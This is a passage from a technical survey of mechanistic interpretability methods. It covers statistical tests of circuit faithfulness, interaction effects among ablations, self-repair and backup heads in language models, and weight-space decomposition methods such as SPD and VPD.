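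Some of the errors depend on the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced the object in the 137 prompts whose errors the additions had recovered, so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to", but only in the information that the added heads read from that word. The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held constant the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So in many cases the object weakens the steering, and the name movers copy the wrong name. The published account of the circuit gives the object no role, and the faithfulness score of 0.956 did not reveal this omission.

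### Comparing a circuit with random ones

None of these scores comes with a natural pass mark. Whether 87% faithfulness is impressive depends on how well other circuits of that size would do, so random circuits are a useful yardstick. If $K$ of $N$ random circuits score at least as well as the proposed one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{K+1}{N+1}$$

Comparing a circuit with random circuits estimates how often a random one would do as well. If the circuit beats 99 out of 99 random circuits, then $p = 0.01$, the lowest value possible with 99 comparisons.

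Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed a set of formal tests for published circuits. The tests cover whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is located in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Each property needs its own null hypothesis, the claim that the data would have to contradict:

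- For preservation, the null hypothesis can be that the circuit matches the model no better than a random circuit of the same size.
- For location, it can be that removing the circuit does no more damage than removing a random one.
- For minimality, it can be that removing a given edge changes no more than removing an edge known to be irrelevant, such as one that the researchers have added at random.

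Rejecting the first two null hypotheses shows only that a circuit is better than chance, which is a low standard in a network where most edges barely affect the task. A stricter test uses the null hypothesis that the circuit and the model perform equally well, and the circuit passes if this hypothesis is not rejected. This test is easier to pass with fewer prompts, because small samples rarely provide enough evidence to reject the hypothesis.

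The Docstring circuit passed the minimality test of Shi and colleagues. Removing 20% of the edges from two other circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model, so those circuits contained unnecessary parts. A minimality test doesn't detect missing parts, however. In the experiments of Zhang, Geng and colleagues, the manual Docstring circuit agreed with the model on only 77.1% of the model's successes and 35.8% of its errors, even under mean ablation.

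### Circuits chosen by search

Comparing a circuit with random circuits is fair if researchers fixed the circuit before they saw the scores. Suppose they instead pick the head with the largest measured effect from a model's 384 heads, and all the measured effects are noise. That head still beats the other 383, so comparing it with random heads on the same prompts would give a p-value of about 0.003. A search over sets of heads has far more chances to find a set that looks good by luck.

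New prompts usually solve this problem, because noise in the old ones no longer favours the chosen heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) couldn't always get new prompts in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured how the logit of "various" minus that of "successful" changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word is a correct answer. The Bs came first, last, alternating with the Cs, or in random order.

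Their search for the responsible heads begins with a linear estimate. It ranks heads by how directly their outputs push the two logits apart, ignoring the final normalisation and any effect through later layers. It then intervenes on the leading heads one at a time and builds a set of up to 12 by adding whichever head helps most. Half of the score is removal, the share of the count effect that disappears when the heads are set to zero:

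$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in the output between 150 and 50 Bs. The other half is recovery, which measures how closely the effect returns when the heads' outputs are replaced by their means from the opposite count. The selected sets removed 65.5–91.6% of the effect, compared with 2–7% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

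Every order except the random one has only one prompt for each count, so retesting the heads reuses the prompts that selected them. For the random order, Li and colleagues could use a selection-matched null, which subjects the control to the same search as the real data. They reran the whole search 99 times, each time reassigning the high-count and low-count labels in pairs of prompts. The real search gave a stronger result than all 99 reruns, for a p-value of 0.01.

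The comparison with shuffled labels rules out that the search can find an equally strong result when the labels mean nothing. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that only the selected heads would work. It may also be weak evidence of where the effect is, because shuffled labels leave little count effect to find, so a real effect spread over many heads could also beat the shuffled runs. The evidence for the location comes from the random sets matched by layer, but those sets weren't chosen by a search. A search restricted to random subsets of the heads, with the labels intact, would combine the two controls.

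A circuit is less likely to pass a test by luck if the test uses a different task from the one used to find it. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbolic prompts that asked for "yes" or "no". They then ablated these heads on a task in which the model was given 16 short reports and had to identify which of two states more of them supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. It fell by 0.8 points when they ablated random sets of heads matched by layer, and by 15.2 when they ablated heads selected on the reports. The eight heads matter for both tasks, but they may contribute by writing "yes" or "no" instead of by weighing evidence.

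Li and colleagues also repeated the interventions under eight replacement rules, in separate runs with higher numerical precision, and reported the worst result for each order. A set had to score at least 0.85 on removal and 0.70 on recovery to meet their standard.

| Order of the symbols | Lowest removal | Lowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
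| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads had a substantial effect under every rule, but in each order, removal fell below the required 0.85 under at least one rule. Whether a set meets the standard therefore depends on the rule. Reporting the minimum is good practice because it prevents researchers from choosing the rule that suits their circuit.

### What the proofs cover

Li and colleagues also prove some guarantees. The most concrete is about the initial ranking. With $n$ independent pairs of prompts and $|\mathcal H|$ heads, every head's estimated score is within

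$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true average with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\nu$ limits how much the scores vary between pairs. If the last head on the shortlist and the first one off it differ by more than $2\eta$, the shortlist is certain to be right whenever that bound holds.

For Pythia-410M's 384 heads, with 48 pairs and 95% confidence, $\eta$ is about $0.63\nu$, so the two heads would have to differ by about $1.27\nu$. The search kept 192 heads at this stage, and neighbours in the middle of the ranking are unlikely to be that far apart. With 2,000 pairs, the required difference would still be about $0.2\nu$. Even when the guarantee applies, it covers only the ranking by linear scores, not the effects of intervening.

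Another theorem shows that if the measured effect of intervening on a set of heads differs from the sum of their linear scores by at most $\varepsilon$, then the combined removal and recovery score is within $\varepsilon/|\Delta|$ of the value that the linear scores predict. But the theorem assumes the limit $\varepsilon$ and gives no way to calculate it. Across 500 sampled sets per order, the summed scores correlated at 0.84–0.92 with the measured effect of ablation, which makes them useful for choosing candidates but doesn't bound the error for any particular set.

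A third result is a theorem that adding heads greedily achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value. It requires, among other things, that adding a head never lowers the value, but in the audits, 17–31% of additions lowered the score the search was maximising. The theorem also uses a different score, without the penalty for overshooting, so it gives no guarantee for the sets the search selected.

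## Removing several components at once, and compensation by the rest

Even if researchers measure exactly what a model loses when they ablate each component alone, they can't add up these losses to find what it would lose if they ablated several together. The table shows this for three metrics that depend on two components, each of which outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated.

| Metric | Role of the components | Drop without $a$ | Drop without $b$ | Sum of the two | Drop without both |
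|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | Each adds its own share | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $a + b - ab$ | Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $ab$ | The metric needs both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two components are redundant if either is enough to maintain the metric, and removing both then lowers it by more than the sum of the individual losses. If both are necessary, removing either one eliminates the whole metric, so adding the two losses counts the same loss twice.

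### The interaction between two ablations

Let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the changes that two ablations make to two activations. The joint change in the metric differs from the sum of the single changes by

$$I_{ij} = M(a+\delta_i+\delta_j) - M(a+\delta_i) - M(a+\delta_j) + M(a) \approx \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

$H_{ij}$ is the block of the Hessian that describes how the metric's gradient with respect to activation $i$ changes as activation $j$ changes. Actually patching each component on its own, instead of estimating the effect from gradients, removes the single-component Taylor error. But it doesn't measure $H_{ij}$, which matters only when both activations change.

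For $a + b - ab$, the mixed derivative is −1 and both changes are −1, so the interaction is −1 and accounts for the entire loss. For $ab$, the interaction is +1, which cancels half of the sum of the individual effects. The function $\min(1, a+b)$ has the same redundancy as $a + b - ab$, but its Hessian at $a = b = 1$ is zero because the slope changes only at $a + b = 1$. The approximation therefore misses the interaction, which only a joint ablation reveals.

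Double counting also occurs along a path. Suppose component $P$ passes a signal to $Q$, which writes it to the output. Ablating either one loses the whole signal, and once $Q$ has a fixed value, ablating $P$ has no further effect. This happens even if every step is linear. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives an exact formula that covers this case. Let $h(s,t)$ be the output after a fraction $s$ of one ablation and a fraction $t$ of the other. Then

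$$I = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt$$

For the path from $P$ to $Q$, $h = (1-s)(1-t)$, so the interaction is +1. For components that work side by side, the integrand is $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$ at each point. Khemais tested five IOI prompt pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found interactions between ablations at different layers on three of them.

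Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. A faithfulness test of the 26-head IOI circuit ablates the other 118 heads, so its result can include interactions within 6,903 pairs and many more larger groups, none of which are included in the scores for single heads.

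Ablation effects in real models can be far from additive. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads after the circuit therefore raised the logit difference by about 1.

Even the effect of patching a single component contains an interaction, because the rest of the model must run on one of the two prompts. In noising it runs on the clean prompt, and in denoising on the counterfactual one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by $\delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B$, where $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is an average of the Hessian between them. If the prompts are similar, both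 differences are small and so is their product.

Measurements on GPT-2 small fit this. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names and 0.509 with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

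Compiled models are an easier test than trained ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction between a component and its bypass in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. A perfect score on such models is therefore weak evidence that a gradient method can handle interactions.

### What a ranking by single scores leaves out

Redundant components are the most serious problem for a circuit made of the top-scoring parts. Suppose the metric is $(a + b - ab) + 0.2c$, with all three outputs at 1. Ablating $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change the metric, while ablating $c$ lowers it by 0.2. A one-component circuit chosen by these scores therefore contains only $c$ and reproduces a sixth of the metric, whereas a circuit with only $a$ would reproduce five sixths. The gradients at this point give the same ranking as the exact single effects, so estimating those effects more accurately wouldn't help.

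Components on the same path make selecting a circuit less difficult, since the circuit needs all of them. But their scores add up to more than the path contributes, so the sum of a circuit's scores doesn't predict its faithfulness.

Denoising would find $a$ and $b$, but it can miss components that have little effect unless others are active too. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising gives near-zero scores to the heads that detect a repeated name for this reason. Noising gives low scores to the backup heads. Methods that learn a ranking or a set of switches can partly avoid both problems, because they take their gradients while many other parts are already ablated.

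Redundancy also explains how patching one component can flip an answer that no single ablation changes. Suppose three components each write −1, and the model answers "no" because the total is negative. On a prompt whose answer is "yes", each writes +3. Copying one of these values into the run on the first prompt raises the total from −3 to +1 and flips the answer, but setting the same component to zero raises it only to −2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) generalises this. In its model, the effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values on two prompts, whereas the effect of ablating it depends on its value on the present prompt, and neither effect limits the other.

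### Self-repair

The backup heads of the IOI circuit are the standard case of redundancy in a language model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name movers of GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. When they also ablated the eight known backup heads, the combined effect was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone.

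McGrath and colleagues (2023) also found such compensation in Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. When they ablated whole layers, later layers made up for part of the lost contribution. Some of this compensation came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's leading prediction. When an ablation weakens that prediction, these MLPs lower its logit less.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in IOI to a similar mechanism in two negative heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is already about to output. Removing the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress. The backup heads compensate differently.

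Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of a single task. When they resampled a head, they compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head's own output adds to that logit.

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

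If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, and removing this direct effect lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely correlated with the change in the logit when the head was removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

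Part of it, possibly 30%, came from the final normalisation alone, which inflates the logits when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. If its divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect that falls by 0.5, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. A 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the decrease.

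The replacement rule affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that carry much of the verdict, which they call the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

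Let the core's activation be $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint between these values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Any replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes what distinguishes the two statements, and −1 replaces the activation with the partner's value. Doses from −1 to 1 are the pair's natural range. Below −1, the core carries a stronger signal for the wrong verdict than the partner produces.

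Applying the same intervention rule to every prompt produces many different doses. Suppose a core neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses and doubles the signal, and +2 for the false statement, which strengthens the signal for the right verdict. Mean ablation with a mean of 2 gives both statements a dose of 0. But if another pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same mean is a dose of −5 for the first statement. With resampling, the dose depends on the donor's activation.

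To see how the rest of the model responds, Ahmad and colleagues held the core at a chosen dose and measured how much another unit $r$ supported the right verdict. They did this by swapping $r$'s activation for its value on the partner, with the partner's core also dosed, and recording how far the preference for the right verdict fell. Within the natural range, they describe this contribution as a straight line:

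$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Units with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ are counterweights, which oppose the core's signal, and units with a positive slope are relays, which pass it on.

A counterweight looks like a repair mechanism when a researcher deletes the core. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 when the core's signal is gone, so deletion raises its contribution by 1. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, and its contribution rises only because it has less signal to oppose. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

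Under the earlier view, backups are dormant and switch on when the main component fails. A backup should therefore stay near its resting level until the main component's signal falls below some threshold. Deletion tests only one signal level, so it can't distinguish this threshold response from a linear one.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

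These results support the account less strongly than "68 of 81 follow the law" suggests. A reliable slope shows that a unit responds to the core, but not that it responds in a straight line. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so they favour a smooth response over an abrupt one but don't rule out a gentle curve. Adding a quadratic term changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different among other units.

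The main experiments cover one task and one token position. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work differently.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues audited. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing it does.

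### When a local slope can predict a large intervention

Gradients can account for compensation if it is a fixed linear response. The backward pass from the metric to the core runs through the compensating components, so the core's gradient includes their opposing effect. A gradient and an ablation would then both show a modest total effect for the core, even if its direct effect is large. But the gradient would leave out the response of a backup component that is inactive until its input crosses a threshold, because that component's slope is zero in the intact model.

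The prediction should hold best when the replacement value is in the natural range between the two prompts, as in a swap with a matched counterfactual. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses saturate, so extrapolating linearly predicts too large a change. Zero ablation, or mean ablation on a pair with little contrast, can easily exceed that dose. However, Ahmad and colleagues didn't compare their slopes with gradients, and saturated attention can make a gradient wrong even within the natural range.

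A backup can also be hard to find by its own score even when the slope is fixed. Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. The unit contributes 0 in the intact model, so it appears idle, but it contributes 1 when the core's signal disappears. The backup shows up in $\gamma_r$, which is an interaction term because it measures how one unit's contribution changes with another's activation.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

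Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model can always tell a backup from an irrelevant component. Suppose the metric is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two components and both equal 1. The gradient and ablation effect of $b$ are then zero, as they would be for a component that has no effect on the metric, and only removing $a$ reveals the difference.

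Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), starts from a set $S$ of main components that the researcher supplies. It ablates every other component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already removed, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

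Here $z_K$ is the logit vector after ablating the set $K$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ gives the average squared size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. Before $\mathcal{E}$ is applied, the difference between the two changes equals the sum of all interactions between $u$ and one or more members of $S$. For three name movers there are seven such interactions, and CoAx captures their total without measuring each one.

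Gong and colleagues tested this on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three name movers. Each figure is the probability that a method ranks a random one of the eight backup heads above a random non-backup head, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Ranking by | State of the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
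| AtP\* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the AtP\* estimate | Both, compared | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (CoAx) | Both, compared | 0.941 |

The gradient-based comparison did almost as well as CoAx, so calculating gradients before and after a large ablation can find these backups. In the intact model, even exact ablation did worse than the better gradient methods. The state of the model when researchers measure an effect matters more than whether they measure it exactly or estimate it.

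A general disturbance of the model doesn't explain the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths to the name movers that did about as much damage when removed. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

The labels favour CoAx somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. But the selected heads also passed a causal test. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell sharply. Adding the heads to a circuit without backups cut the measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. On eight other models, adding the heads CoAx chose made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads.

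CoAx can't show whether backup components switch on or respond linearly, because it compares only two states of the model and a straight line fits any two points.

### Training a decomposition to survive joint ablation

CoAx needs a known set of main components, and testing every combination is impossible. Another group of methods makes joint ablation part of training. These methods aim to split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that researchers can remove in any combination on inputs that don't use them.

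Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (Braun et al., 2025) used gradients to score each part on each input, then trained the $k$ highest-scoring parts to reproduce the model's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dropped this approach in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, partly because gradient attributions often approximate causal importance poorly. The earlier method also required choosing $k$ in advance, and a poor choice could produce the wrong parts.

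Their replacement, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, called subcomponents. For each input, a small trained network predicts the importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may lose any fraction of its strength. The altered model has to match the original's output, and a penalty on the importance values pushes them towards 0. Gradient descent still does the training, but a subcomponent counts as unimportant only if the output survives its random removal together with others.

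SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. In one, which represents five features in two dimensions, the subcomponents pointed in the right directions, and their lengths averaged 99% of the correct value, compared with about 90% for the older method. In another, the older method split an output matrix into about 100 parts, one per input feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the model always uses together, which suggests that the matrix is a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the older method's result to a poor choice of $k$.

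Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of removals of unimportant parts is stricter than requiring it only when all of them are removed at once. A false decomposition can satisfy the weaker requirement. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does. In the extreme, someone could invent a separate part for every training input that reproduces the right output there, and call all the others unimportant on that input. Each part would pass when run alone, but together they would just be a lookup table. The stricter requirement rules this out, because the parts invented for other inputs would interfere when left in.

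Random sampling enforces that requirement only on average. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. Random values of $r_c$ typically move the logit by about 0.09. Removing only the downward half raises the logit by 5, but random sampling will practically never produce that combination.

This weakness became serious when the method's developers moved on to language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that a deliberate search could make decompositions trained only on random removals perform worse than random. Their method, VPD, therefore adds an adversary that uses gradient ascent to find the values of $r_c$ that do the most harm.

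In the evaluations, the adversary has to use the same values of $r_c$ for every text in a batch of 128, so it can't tailor them to one input. This restriction is meant to prevent it from succeeding only by exploiting tiny accidental effects, as in the example with 1,000 subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which 205 were important at a typical token position. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.84 under random removals and 2.94 when only the subcomponents with nonzero importance were kept. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training compute.

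The decomposition was robust only to a short adversarial search. The divergence between the altered and original outputs rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore still change the output substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues think decompositions can be made more robust, but they don't know how robust one must be before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an account of the whole model.

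Decomposing a whole model also takes a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use less by separating out only the parts that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder.

Bushnaq and colleagues use VPD to find the subcomponents in their circuits by ablation, but they use gradient attributions to draw the edges between them. They warn that these attributions tend to underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax.
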